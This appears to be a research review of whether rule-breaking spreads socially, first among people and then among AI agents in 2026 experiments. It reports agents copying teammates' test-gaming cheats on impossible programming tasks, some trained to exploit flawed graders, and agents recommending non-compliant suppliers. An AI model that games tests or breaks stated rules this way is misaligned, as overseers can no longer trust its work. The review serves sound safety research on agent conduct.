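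The number of exposures and the number of sources are easy to confuse. An experimenter can separate them by showing an agent either five acts of cheating by one teammate or one act by each of five teammates. If the agent cheats much more in the second case, the contagion is at least partly complex, meaning that it depends on exposure to multiple sources.

Centola and Macy compared clustered networks, in which a person's contacts mostly know one another, with networks in which they had replaced some local ties with random ones. Random ties speed up a simple contagion by linking distant parts of a network. But a single random tie can't carry a complex contagion, because it gives the person at the far end only one source, which isn't enough to persuade them. For example, if people stand in a ring and each is tied to the two nearest people on either side, a behaviour that needs two sources can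 jump across the ring only if three suitably placed ties connect the two sides.

In simulations of 40,000 people with eight contacts each, behaviours that people could pick up from a single contact (simple contagions) spread faster as the share of random ties grew. When people needed two contacts to adopt a behaviour before they did, a moderate share of random ties also helped, but above about 10% the behaviour almost always failed to spread. When they needed three, the limit was about 3%.

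This prediction depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds instead that long ties help the behaviour spread when thresholds are noisy. Centola and Macy also tried probabilistic thresholds, but found that random ties still slowed complex contagions and eventually stopped them. They attribute this to people in their simulation giving up the behaviour when too few of their contacts shared it. Whether long ties help or hinder may therefore depend on how often people join after seeing only one contact do so, and on whether they then keep up the behaviour.

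### Experiments on networks and tipping points

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the prediction about clustering on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. He gave each participant six or eight anonymous "health buddies", whom they could not contact or replace. The behaviour he studied was registering for an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. When someone registered, the system emailed their buddies an invitation to join.

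Centola ran six trials, each comparing a clustered network with a random network of the same size (98, 128 or 144 people). He assigned people to positions at random and started each network with a signal from one position. After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered for the forum, compared with 38% in the random networks, and registration had spread more than four times as fast in the clustered ones. People were significantly more likely to register after a second signal than after one, and a third signal had a smaller effect. Under 15% of those who registered after one signal returned to the forum, compared with over 30% of those who registered after two.

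Since every signal came from a different buddy, these individual responses can't show whether people needed several sources or only repeated reminders. The comparison between networks is better evidence for complex contagion, because a simple contagion should have spread better in the random networks. But the behaviour still reached more than a third of people in the random networks, so clustering helped but wasn't essential.

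*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on tipping points. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on one name.

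The researchers then added confederates who persistently used a different name. They ran five trials, each with one group in which confederates made up less than 25% of the population and one in which they made up at least 25%:

| Confederates' share of the group | Other members who had adopted the new name |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (at most 21%) | 6% on average in the final round |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
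| 31% | Everyone |

In one trial, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success. The results fit a model in which people choose whichever name would have paid best in their last dozen or so encounters. In this model, the tipping point is 24.3% for large populations and lower when people remember fewer encounters.

Neither experiment studied misconduct. Joining a health forum breaks no rule, and Centola notes that it takes much less effort than most changes in health behaviour. In the naming experiment, both names were equally acceptable, and people switched because they were paid for matching their partner. A commenter loses no such payment by staying polite in a hostile thread, and an agent that cheats on a test gains from it whatever its teammates do. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure, and they mention online civility and bullying only as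 possible applications. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect the rest of a team of agents to start cheating once a quarter of them do.

### Calculating whether violations will grow

A more general approach is to measure how people respond to different numbers of violations and calculate the tipping point, if there is one. Suppose that everyone in a large group acts once per round, after seeing n acts drawn at random from the previous round. Let x be the share of those acts that were violations, and let f(j) be the probability that a person commits a violation after seeing j of them. The chance that exactly j of the n acts are violations follows the binomial distribution, so the share in the next round is

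next share = Σ Binomial(n, j; x) × f(j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, n

where Binomial(n, j; x) = [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × x^j × (1 − x)^(n − j).

This works like Granovetter's procedure, except that each person sees only a sample of the group and responds with some probability. The group again settles where the curve plotting the next share against the current share crosses the diagonal from above. People may respond differently, as long as f(j) is their average response and samples are assigned at random.

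When violations are rare, hardly anyone sees two or more. The chance of seeing one is about nx and the chance of seeing none is about 1 − nx, which gives

next share ≈ (1 − nx) × f(0) + nx × f(1) = f(0) + n[f(1) − f(0)] × x

The slope of the curve at a low share of violations is therefore n × [f(1) − f(0)]. This is the propagation factor, the number by which a small share of violations is multiplied from one round to the next. It is also the number of further violations that one violation causes, because on average n people see each violation, and each person's probability of committing one rises by f(1) − f(0).

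If the slope is above 1, a small outbreak grows until the curve bends back to the diagonal. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out, though violations continue at a low level if some people commit them without seeing any. Suppose each person sees four acts, and the chance of committing a violation is 1% after seeing none and 11% after seeing one. The slope is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, and violations settle at about 0.01 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.7%. If the chance after seeing one violation were 36%, the slope would be 1.4 and violations would spread.

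The human data on trolling suggest a slope well below 1. If each of the three troll posts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment contributed equally to its effect on people in a good mood, the slope would be 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, which is consistent with their finding that trolling did not build up over the discussion. Comparing CNN.com flag rates after no flags and after one flag among four comments gives 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, even without allowing for shared causes. If every violation adds equally to the next person's chance of committing one, the slope cannot exceed 1, because it equals f(n) − f(0), the difference between two probabilities. A small outbreak can therefore grow only if the first violation someone sees has more than a proportional share of the effect.

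Violations can have a tipping point at a higher share even if the slope is below 1. Suppose people always commit a violation after seeing at least two and never do otherwise. One violation has no effect, so the slope at a low share is zero. But if people see four acts, violations spread to everyone once their share passes about 23%. If they see eight, the tipping point falls to about 4%, because they are much more likely to see two violations. The slope could even be negative if a lone violation reduces further ones, as Cialdini and colleagues suggested for litter. Researchers therefore need to measure f(j) across the whole range of j, not just f(0) and f(1).

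Researchers have studied language models in a similar way, but for opinions rather than rule-breaking. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeatedly told one agent in a group what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, almost all the response curves had the same general S shape, which varied with how strongly the model followed the majority and which opinion it preferred. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs allowed two stable outcomes, one of them contrary to the model's own preference. In one test, the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50. The 50 changed sides and did not change back after the 35 had left, even though no agent remembered earlier rounds.

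### Separating contagion from shared causes

All of these calculations require f(j) to measure the effect of exposure. If researchers estimate it from ordinary records, shared causes can make violations appear to spread when they don't. Suppose that half of all threads are calm, with 2% of comments breaking the rules, and half are heated, with 50% breaking them, and that no commenter influences any other. After four acceptable comments, the thread is probably calm, and the next comment breaks the rules about 5% of the time. If one of the four was a violation, the thread is probably heated, and the next comment breaks the rules about 39% of the time. Even without contagion, the apparent slope is 4 × 0.34, or about 1.4.

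People's tendency to befriend others like themselves can also look like contagion, even when researchers adjust for many traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics to test whether adoption of another online service was contagious. An unmeasured trait could still have made users both befriend each other and adopt the service.

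Other researchers have used one-sided friendships to distinguish contagion from shared causes. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a shared cause should affect them equally. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on one another. People tended to befriend others like themselves and to name friends near the middle of the range on a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, named friends still appeared to influence the people who named them more than the reverse.

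Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another simulation, people chose between two options at random and then kept copying randomly chosen contacts, most of whom shared a trait with them. The trait soon predicted people's choices, although it had no effect on those choices, and the direction of the association reversed during a single run. Copying could similarly make one model look more prone to misconduct than another on a feed where agents mostly read others built on the same model.

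Random assignment avoids these problems. To estimate f(j) for agents, an experimenter can randomly assign copies of the same agent to receive records with zero, one, two or more violations, while keeping the task and the number of submissions the same.

To test for contagion in existing data, Shalizi and Thomas propose repeatedly splitting a network into two random halves and checking whether one half's past behaviour predicts what the other does next. The test ignores who is friends with whom, so it avoids the bias that arises because people choose friends like themselves. But they warn that it may have very little power to detect real contagion. An event that affects everyone, such as an upsetting news story, could also make one half's behaviour predict the other's without any contagion.

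### Epidemic models of online hostility

Researchers have also applied disease models to online behaviour. The standard SIR model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its basic reproduction number, R₀, plays the same role as the slope above, in that an outbreak grows only if R₀ is greater than 1. Extended versions add a delay between exposure and infection, or sceptics who see the content and reject it.

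There is little evidence that these models fit the spread of hostility. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (2026) lists several earlier models of hate speech and one of toxicity on Twitter, but presents them as applications of the method and does not report how well they matched the data. According to *Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025), most such work concerns rumours and misinformation, and toxicity as a contagion has received limited attention.

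*Analyzing mob dynamics in social media networks using epidemiology model* (2025) reports an accurate fit to about 235,000 tweets from April to June 2020. But the tweets were about COVID-19, so the result shows that the model can follow the rise and fall of a topic, not that it can follow the spread of abuse. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises the basic SIR model for predicting that nearly everyone is eventually exposed to misinformation whenever R₀ is above 1. This criticism is overstated, since in that model an R₀ of 1.1 leads to infection of only about 18% of the population. However, the paper is right that real cascades often spread slowly and incompletely.

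A close fit between the model and data on hostility would not show how the hostility spread. Centola and Macy point out that simple and complex contagions can produce the same S-shaped curve, and a news event that gradually angers more people could also produce one. A stricter test would estimate f(j) by randomising what people see, then check whether the recursion predicts the share of violations in later rounds.

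## Testing whether one agent's violation changes what another does

To find out how agents respond to one another's rule-breaking, a researcher has to control what each agent reads. In such an experiment, copies of one agent get the same problem and rule, and only the record of other agents' work differs. Four studies from 2026 come close to this design. In all four, another agent's conduct, or a report of someone's conduct, changed what some models did. The size of the effect and the models susceptible to it varied between studies.

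### Designing a clean test

A clean test has seven steps:

1. Choose a task with a clearly stated rule and something to gain by breaking it. Give the agent an honest way out, such as reporting that the task is impossible.
2. Run the agent alone, to find out how often the task by itself leads to a violation.
3. Put the agent in a team whose shared record is still empty. It has nothing to copy yet, so any change must come from the team instructions.
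4. Fill the record with honest work, to find out whether reading teammates' submissions matters even when nobody has cheated.
5. Replace one honest submission with a violation and change nothing else. The rise from the previous step is the effect of exposure.
6. Write down in advance what counts as a violation, and have someone who doesn't know what each agent saw apply that definition.
7. Repeat the comparison on several problems and with several models, often enough that chance can't explain the difference.

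The first agent's violation also shouldn't change what the other agent stands to gain. Programming tasks meet this condition, because a faulty test is just as faulty whatever a teammate does, but games may not. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with default instructions drifted toward antisocial behaviour while playing social dilemma games with other agents. However, a selfish opponent can reduce the reward for cooperating, so an agent might turn selfish without picking up the behaviour from its opponent.

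### Vaid's experiments with one model

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, and fixed the design, sample size, main outcome and analysis of each one before it began. Each agent had an impossible programming problem, a rule against cheating on the tests and the option of writing ABORT. The first two experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, and covered most of the steps above:

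| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% (4 of 60) | 1 |
| A working cheat, with no author named | 20% (12 of 60) | 1 |
| An empty team record | 33% (133 of 408) | 2, first round |
| A record with only honest work | 4% | 2, later rounds |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | 2, later rounds |

The rise from 7% to 33% can't be contagion, because the record was empty in the first round. Vaid traced it to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated after he removed it from the team instructions. Comparing lone agents with exposed team members would have made some of this effect look like contagion.

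The difference between 94% and 4%, the most striking result, probably overstates the effect of exposure. Vaid planted no cheats in Experiment 2, so what an agent saw depended on what its teammates had already done with the same problem. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others. On a tempting problem, teammates are more likely to have cheated, and the agent is more likely to cheat whatever it sees. Only 4% of agents who saw only honest work cheated, far below the 33% who cheated with an empty record. Either the honest work discouraged cheating, or those agents had mostly been given problems that tempted nobody.

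Experiment 16 avoids this difficulty because Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record. When the record showed none, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, and when it showed one, 96% did. This increase of 52 percentage points is smaller than the 90-point difference in the comparison without planted cheats. It is much larger than the 12 points by which troll posts raised trolling among people in a good mood, although those people gained nothing by trolling.

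A record of honest work can also affect whether agents cheat. In Experiment 13, Vaid filled the record with the work of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, and 14% of agents cheated. In teams of the same size with an empty record, none of the 155 agents cheated. The failed submissions may have shown agents that honest code would not pass. Researchers who compare a record containing a cheat only with an empty record could mistake this effect for copying.

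#### Where the cheat comes from

The example cheat in Experiment 1 raised the cheating rate only from 7% to 20%, a much smaller effect than in later experiments. Telling agents that it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. The effect may have been small partly because the experimenters wrote the cheat. In Experiment 4, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Researchers who test agents with an example they wrote themselves may therefore wrongly conclude that agents resist bad examples in general.

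Experiment 4 also compared a teammate's cheat with the same code presented as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the code when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. Most of the effect therefore didn't require a teammate, though attributing the code to one increased the copying.

### From one model to several

Vaid used gpt-5.6-luna for about 80% of the sessions (16,129 of 20,111), and nearly half of all sessions belong to a single experiment on large networks. The total is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence for any one comparison, which typically rests on 84 agents per condition. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how agents act once a cheat is visible but provide little evidence of how often one would appear in ordinary use.

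In Experiment 16, he varied the number of accepted cheats for three OpenAI models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three | Odds multiplied by the first cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | about 30 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | about 62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | about 7 |

Seeing one cheat raised cheating by 80% to 93% as much as seeing three did. Whether a small outbreak grows depends mostly on how agents respond to a single cheat, because few agents see more than one while cheating is rare. The agents also showed no sign of the reversal that Cialdini and colleagues reported for litter, where a lone violation in tidy surroundings made people behave better. In Experiment 10, Vaid placed one cheat in a record of six teammates' submissions, and 61 of 80 agents cheated.

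In Experiment 15, he gave the accepted cheat to other models. Exposure increased cheating in every OpenAI model he tested and in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The small models received the files in their prompt and gave a single reply, so their results don't show how they would behave as agents with tools.

Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 sessions where it could see an accepted cheat. The reports show that it had noticed the fault, so it did not stay honest because it missed the chance to cheat. With zero violations in 84 sessions, its true violation rate could still be up to about 4%, and it could be higher on problems unlike these.

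Vaid pooled ten comparisons with 1,779 agents and found that seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119 (95% confidence interval 72 to 197). That would raise a 7% chance of cheating to about 90%. A second pooling method gave 63, but it leaves out any model that never cheated in either condition, so its estimate applies only to models that cheat at least sometimes. Vaid planned the pooling after the experiments but before fitting the first pooled model.

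### Direct exposure in fourteen models

Hu and colleagues tested fourteen models, using two other small open models as the source of cheating. They first trained each source on documents about the testing environment, then rewarded it for passing a flawed grader until it learned to cheat. They then gave the model under test three, five or ten of a source's submissions that had passed the grader, to use as references while solving a new problem. The references were all for other problems, so the model could not simply reuse an answer.

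The two sources favoured different tricks. One trick looked like ordinary supporting code, while the other had no visible connection to the problem. With ten references, the models cheated in the following share of submissions:

| Model under test | Trick resembling supporting code | Trick unrelated to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
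| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Six other open models | at most 0.6% | at most 0.6% |

As a control, Hu and colleagues took references from versions of the source agents that had gone through only one of the two stages of training. With these references, no model cheated in more than 2.1% of its submissions, so the high rates in the table come from the cheats in the references and not from the presence of a teammate's code. The study used 163 problems, with three runs of each, so a few odd problems are unlikely to have produced the pattern.

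Increasing the number of references from three to ten mattered more for some models than for others. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% to 84.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 9.2% to 40.9%, while Claude Opus 5's barely changed, from 15.1% to 17.4%.

#### Low copying can mean inability

Some of the near-zero rates may reflect limited skill instead of good conduct. Another experiment by Hu and colleagues supports this reading for two of the open models, which evidently would use a trick once a plan spelled it out. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the first trick from ten pieces of code, but it cheated on 16.0% of problems at the first attempt when the same source agent wrote a plan in ordinary language for it to implement. With the same change, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rate rose from 0.0% to 12.9%. Neither model cheated when the plans came from a clean agent.

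GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so inability is a less likely explanation in its case. But it behaved well partly because it had only one attempt. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues returned the test results to agents whose first attempt had failed and let them revise their code for up to eight rounds. With the first source, GPT-5.5 cheated in 14.5% of these cases after seeing three references and 24.9% after seeing ten. Repeated failure may have caused some of this cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised average cheating from 33% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks, with no teammate involved.

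To tell whether an agent can't use a trick or is holding back, a researcher can add a condition that explicitly permits it. If the agent uses the trick successfully with permission but not after seeing a teammate use it, the low rate of copying reflects restraint. If the agent fails even with permission, the test doesn't show whether it is willing to break a rule.

### Why models rank differently

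Vaid found that OpenAI's models were easily led into breaking rules, while Anthropic's model was not. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations the most and that GPT-5.5 was among the best behaved. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different versions. Versions can differ greatly even within a family, as the drop from 84.9% in Claude Opus 4.7 to 17.4% in Claude Opus 5 shows. Several features of the design could also change how the models rank.

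The clearest difference is that Vaid told every agent not to cheat on the tests, whereas Hu and colleagues told the agents under test to solve each problem and gave them no rule against exploiting the grader. Zhong and colleagues gave models the same impossible problems with stricter and looser instructions, and found that the wording can change both how often models cheat and how they compare with each other. Under the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3, both older OpenAI models, cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest, which told them to stop and explain any inconsistent test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%.

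Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human also has uneven effects. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Vaid gave agents a similar option, but Hu and colleagues did not.

The incentive to cheat also differed. In Vaid's tasks, honest code could never pass, whereas the problems in the other study were hard but solvable. A model that can solve a problem honestly has less reason to cheat, so programming skill may lower the cheating rate on solvable problems but make no difference on impossible ones.

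The two studies also counted different things as cheating. Hu and colleagues counted a submission only if it used one of three known tricks, passed the flawed grader and failed a strict one. Those tricks did not include writing an expected answer directly into the code, the typical cheat in Vaid's experiments. A model that preferred this method could have a cheating rate near zero in Hu and colleagues' study and a high one in Vaid's.

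Even within one study, the ranking of models can reverse when the form of exposure changes. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the first trick from code more often than Llama-3.3-70B (84.9% against 0.0%). When the source wrote plans instead of code, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 6.4% of problems at the first attempt, compared with Llama's 16.0%. Calling one model more prone to contagion than another therefore makes little sense without saying what it saw, what rule it had and which violations counted.

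### Hearing about a violation

In both of these studies, agents saw another agent's actual work. Okamoto and colleagues tested agents that only heard about someone's conduct. Twelve models recommended a supplier for printer toner. The cheapest supplier certified under the environmental regulation cost $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. Some purchase requests ended with a remark about the company's Austin office. In one version, the office had used an uncertified supplier, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400. In another, it had used an uncertified supplier and paid a $4,800 fine. In a third, it had used a certified supplier and passed an audit.

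Telling the models that the office had escaped punishment significantly lowered compliance in only two of them, Nemotron 3 Super (by 41 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (by 28 points). Compliance rose sharply in several models when they were told that the office had been fined. With a system prompt that described a small fine and a low risk of an audit, this news raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%.

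The bad example lowered compliance by at least eight points in ten of the twelve models that Okamoto and colleagues tested. Averaged over all twelve models and all four levels of fine, compliance was 73% with no remark and 58% after a remark that the office had escaped. The good example, a remark that the office had complied, had an effect of about the same size in the other direction. It raised average compliance to 88%, close to the 90% after a remark about the fine.

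The story in which the office broke the rule and escaped punishment lowered compliance, while the one in which it was fined raised it, so the consequence mattered more than the violation. These effects therefore aren't purely social. An agent that hears the office escaped punishment also learns that the risk is small and the saving real, so it may change its recommendation by weighing the two rather than by following the office's example. The story about the compliant office is ambiguous in the same way, because it mentions an audit.

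Models also differed in which story affected their compliance more. Average compliance for GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant of the twelve, rose from 32% to only 42% when it was told about the fine, but to 73% when it was told that the office had complied.

#### A teammate's confession

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, removed the news about fines and audits but still exposed the agents only to words. They put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three, gave each agent a different impossible programming task, and added a scripted fourth teammate to each team. In some teams, this teammate posted that it had hard-coded the expected value to pass the faulty test and that "everyone does it". In others, it posted that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained why. In the rest, it stayed silent. The researchers assigned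 these conditions at random and registered their hypotheses in advance.

Cheating was 62.9% with a silent teammate, 66.2% after a confession and 55.7% after the honest message. Behind these modest differences, the seven models varied enormously:

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate | Agents that read the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
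| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The confession multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.96, after adjusting for model and task, but most of the rise came from DeepSeek, and Kimi's rate fell slightly. The honest message had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 0.35, and DeepSeek again responded most. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, as in Vaid's experiment, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't cheat here either.

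Honest teammates reduced cheating here, whereas in Vaid's Experiment 13 they increased it. This may be because of what agents could learn from their teammates. Code that has failed a test shows an agent that honesty doesn't work, while a message explaining that a teammate left the test failing and reported it shows an acceptable alternative to cheating.

#### Reports and actual work

Vaid's agents responded much more strongly to a teammate's code than most agents in the other two studies did to news of a violation. This may be because code supplies a method as well as an example and lets the agent check that the method works, whereas an agent given only a report has to take someone's word for it. In Vaid's Experiment 6, when agents could already see the code, the cheater's endorsement of its own cheat in the team chat did not increase cheating. With the endorsement, 53 of 84 agents cheated,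 compared with 54 of 84 without it.

However, comparing the studies doesn't establish that reports have a weaker effect. The models that responded to the confession already cheated about 80% of the time, so their rates could rise by at most about 20 points, and DeepSeek's rose by the full amount. The purchasing agents faced a different kind of rule and a different temptation. To settle this, a researcher would need to give copies of one agent the same problem with a report of the cheat, the code itself, both or neither.

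### How a test can mislead

#### An unclear rule

An agent may break a vaguely worded rule because it doesn't realize the rule is binding. Okamoto and colleagues told some agents that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and told others only that a regulation covered such purchases. When no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models always complied with the first version. With the second, Gemini 3 Flash complied 40% of the time and Gemma 4 31B complied 32% of the time. The agents that read the stories about the Austin office were given the second version, so some of the "violations" those stories led to may have come from agents that took the regulation for advice.

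Ozer and colleagues told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task counted as accepted only when all tests passed. They didn't explicitly forbid writing the expected answer into the code. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated every time under these instructions. Under Vaid's explicit prohibition, the same model cheated more often after exposure than alone, so its cheating rate alone must have been below 100%.

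#### A baseline that is already high

An agent that always cheats can't be led to cheat more, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash in the study by Ozer and colleagues don't show whether a bad example would influence either model. A high baseline rate of cheating also makes good examples look more powerful than bad ones, because the rate has more room to fall than to rise. A pilot before the main experiment can show whether the task needs a clearer rule or a weaker temptation.

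Timing can hide an effect in the same way. In 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions, the agent had already written the expected answer into its code before the scripted teammate posted anything, and none of these agents opened the message. In the pilot, 36 agents from three models received notice of the message only after deciding to submit, so Ozer and colleagues changed the timing of the notice before the main run. Without a record of what each agent opened, a researcher could mistake such agents for ones that had read the message and resisted it.

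#### Scoring by detector alone

An automatic detector that flags honest code tends to shrink the apparent effect. Suppose that 5% of unexposed agents and 20% of exposed ones cheat, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents in each group. The measured rates will be 9.75% and 24%, so a fourfold increase will look like a roughly 2.5-fold one. If exposed agents more often write honest code that resembles cheating, these false flags can instead create an apparent effect where none exists.

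Vaid dealt with this by having language models check every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest against a written definition, with no indication of which condition each came from. He revised the detector after the first experiment, and at least 99.4% of its flags proved correct in Experiments 2 to 7. The main results count a submission as a cheat only if the detector flagged it, so they can still omit cheats that the detector missed.

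Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions that their criterion had labelled as cheats and confirmed that all of them were. This is strong evidence that the criterion produces few false alarms, but it doesn't measure cheating by methods outside the criterion.

#### Too few problems

Repeating one problem many times shows only how agents handle that problem. Vaid usually ran 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. If outcomes on the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, those 84 agents provide about as much information as 24 independent ones (84 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). He therefore compared agents within each problem. His main pooled analysis also allows for differences in how tempting the problems are, but it assumes that exposure multiplies the odds of a violation by the same amount for every problem.

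Okamoto and colleagues built their main experiments on a single order for toner. They also tried other items, from cleaning supplies to fire extinguishers, and compliance differed by no more than eight percentage points between routine and safety-critical purchases in almost every comparison. Toner is therefore less likely to be a special case, although every item involved the same regulation and the same prices. With 25 requests per condition, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 68%, so the study would miss many real effects on individual models.

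When agents can read one another's messages, the analysis must also account for their influence on one another. Ozer and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole teams at random 2,000 times, so that three teammates did not count as three separate pieces of evidence. The resulting interval for the effect of the confession runs from 1.08 to 4.46, so the confession may have barely changed the odds of cheating or more than quadrupled them.

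## Finding out why agents copy: permission, method or imitation

An agent that opens a teammate's accepted cheat learns that a teammate broke the rule, that the system approved, and how to write code that passes the test. It has also just read some cheating code, and what a language model writes tends to resemble the text before it. Any of these could make exposed agents cheat more. They suggest three explanations, which make different predictions:

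- Permission: the violation, or the approval attached to it, signals that the act is allowed despite the written rule. If so, changing the label on a cheat should change how many agents copy it, and approval should increase cheating even when there is no code to copy.
- Method: the code shows the agent a working trick that it hadn't found. In that case, neither the label nor the author should matter, and agents that already know the trick should be unaffected.
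- Imitation: the model continues the pattern of the text before it, whatever its source. If so, agents should also reproduce features of the text that bring them no advantage.

### The same cheat with different labels

Vaid planted code from an agent that had really cheated in an earlier experiment, then varied the signs of approval around it. One sign was the word "accepted" beside the submission. The other was a sentence telling agents that the system labels a submission as accepted when it passes the visible tests. The results for gpt-5.6-luna were:

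| Cheat in the record | Acceptance sentence | Label | Share that cheated | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | None | 6% (4 of 68) | 3 |
| No | Yes | None | 44% (30 of 68) | 3 |
| Yes | No | None | 64% (54 of 84) | 6 |
| Yes | No | Accepted | 81% (68 of 84) | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | None | 88% (74 of 84) | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Accepted | 96% (81 of 84) | 5 |

The second row is the best evidence for permission. These agents had no example to copy, yet almost half of them cheated. They worked alone, whereas the agents in the first row belonged to a team. Working alone can't explain the result, because in Experiment 1 only 7% of lone agents cheated without the sentence. The 30 agents that cheated also found a trick without help, so not knowing how to cheat wasn't what usually kept agents honest.

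However, agents also learn from the sentence how the system measures success, so some may have cheated because they wanted to succeed rather than because they thought cheating was allowed.

The third row shows that visible approval isn't necessary. Agents that saw the code with no label or acceptance sentence still had a cheating rate of 64%. Removing only the label from the fully approved record lowered cheating by 8 percentage points, and removing only the sentence lowered it by 15. With neither, the rate was 32 points lower than with both, so each sign of approval can apparently substitute for the other. These comparisons are approximate because they combine separate experiments.

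#### Withdrawing approval

In Experiment 9, Vaid left the accepted cheat in place and added a line about the teammate, K2, stating that "this acceptance was reversed after an audit, and K2 was penalized". Copying fell from 96% to 68%. The code was the same and still passed the tests, so neither method nor imitation predicts the drop. But the line also mentions a penalty, which agents may have been trying to avoid. Reversing the acceptance without penalizing anyone would test whether the loss of approval alone reduces copying.

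If the instructions still contained the acceptance sentence, method or imitation would account for only about 24 points of the remaining 68%. The proper baseline would then be closer to 44%, rather than the low rate of cheating among agents that see neither a cheat nor approval.

Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In Vaid's pooled estimate, labelling code as accepted multiplied the odds of copying by 22, compared with labelling the same code as rejected, reversing the acceptance or leaving the code unlabelled. Dividing the odds by 22 would lower a copying rate of 96% to about 52%. The rejected label is harder to interpret than the audit line. Labels were normally based on test results, so an agent could take "rejected" to mean that the code didn't work, although it could run the tests and see that the code passed.

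#### Admitting that the test is faulty

Experiment 17 tested other changes to the accepted record. One was a note above the code with an admission that the visible test was faulty. It reduced copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% in gpt-5.6-terra and from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. The trick still worked, so the drop is again evidence that method and imitation don't fully explain the copying. Agents may have stopped treating a pass as approval once they knew the test was wrong. Alternatively, without the note, some may have mistaken the test's odd expected value for a real requirement.

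Another version told agents that the record was for information and only described what teammates had done. This made little difference to gpt-4.1, which copied 80% of the time instead of 86%. Mistaking the record for instructions therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason agents copy.

### Permission without any code

The purchasing experiments by Okamoto and colleagues largely rule out the possibility that agents copy because they learn a method from one another, since every agent could already see the cheaper, uncertified suppliers. When a manager gave the agents blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to 0% in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. So permission can be enough to make some models break a rule. But a manager has authority that a teammate lacks, so this doesn't show that agents interpret a teammate's violation as permission.

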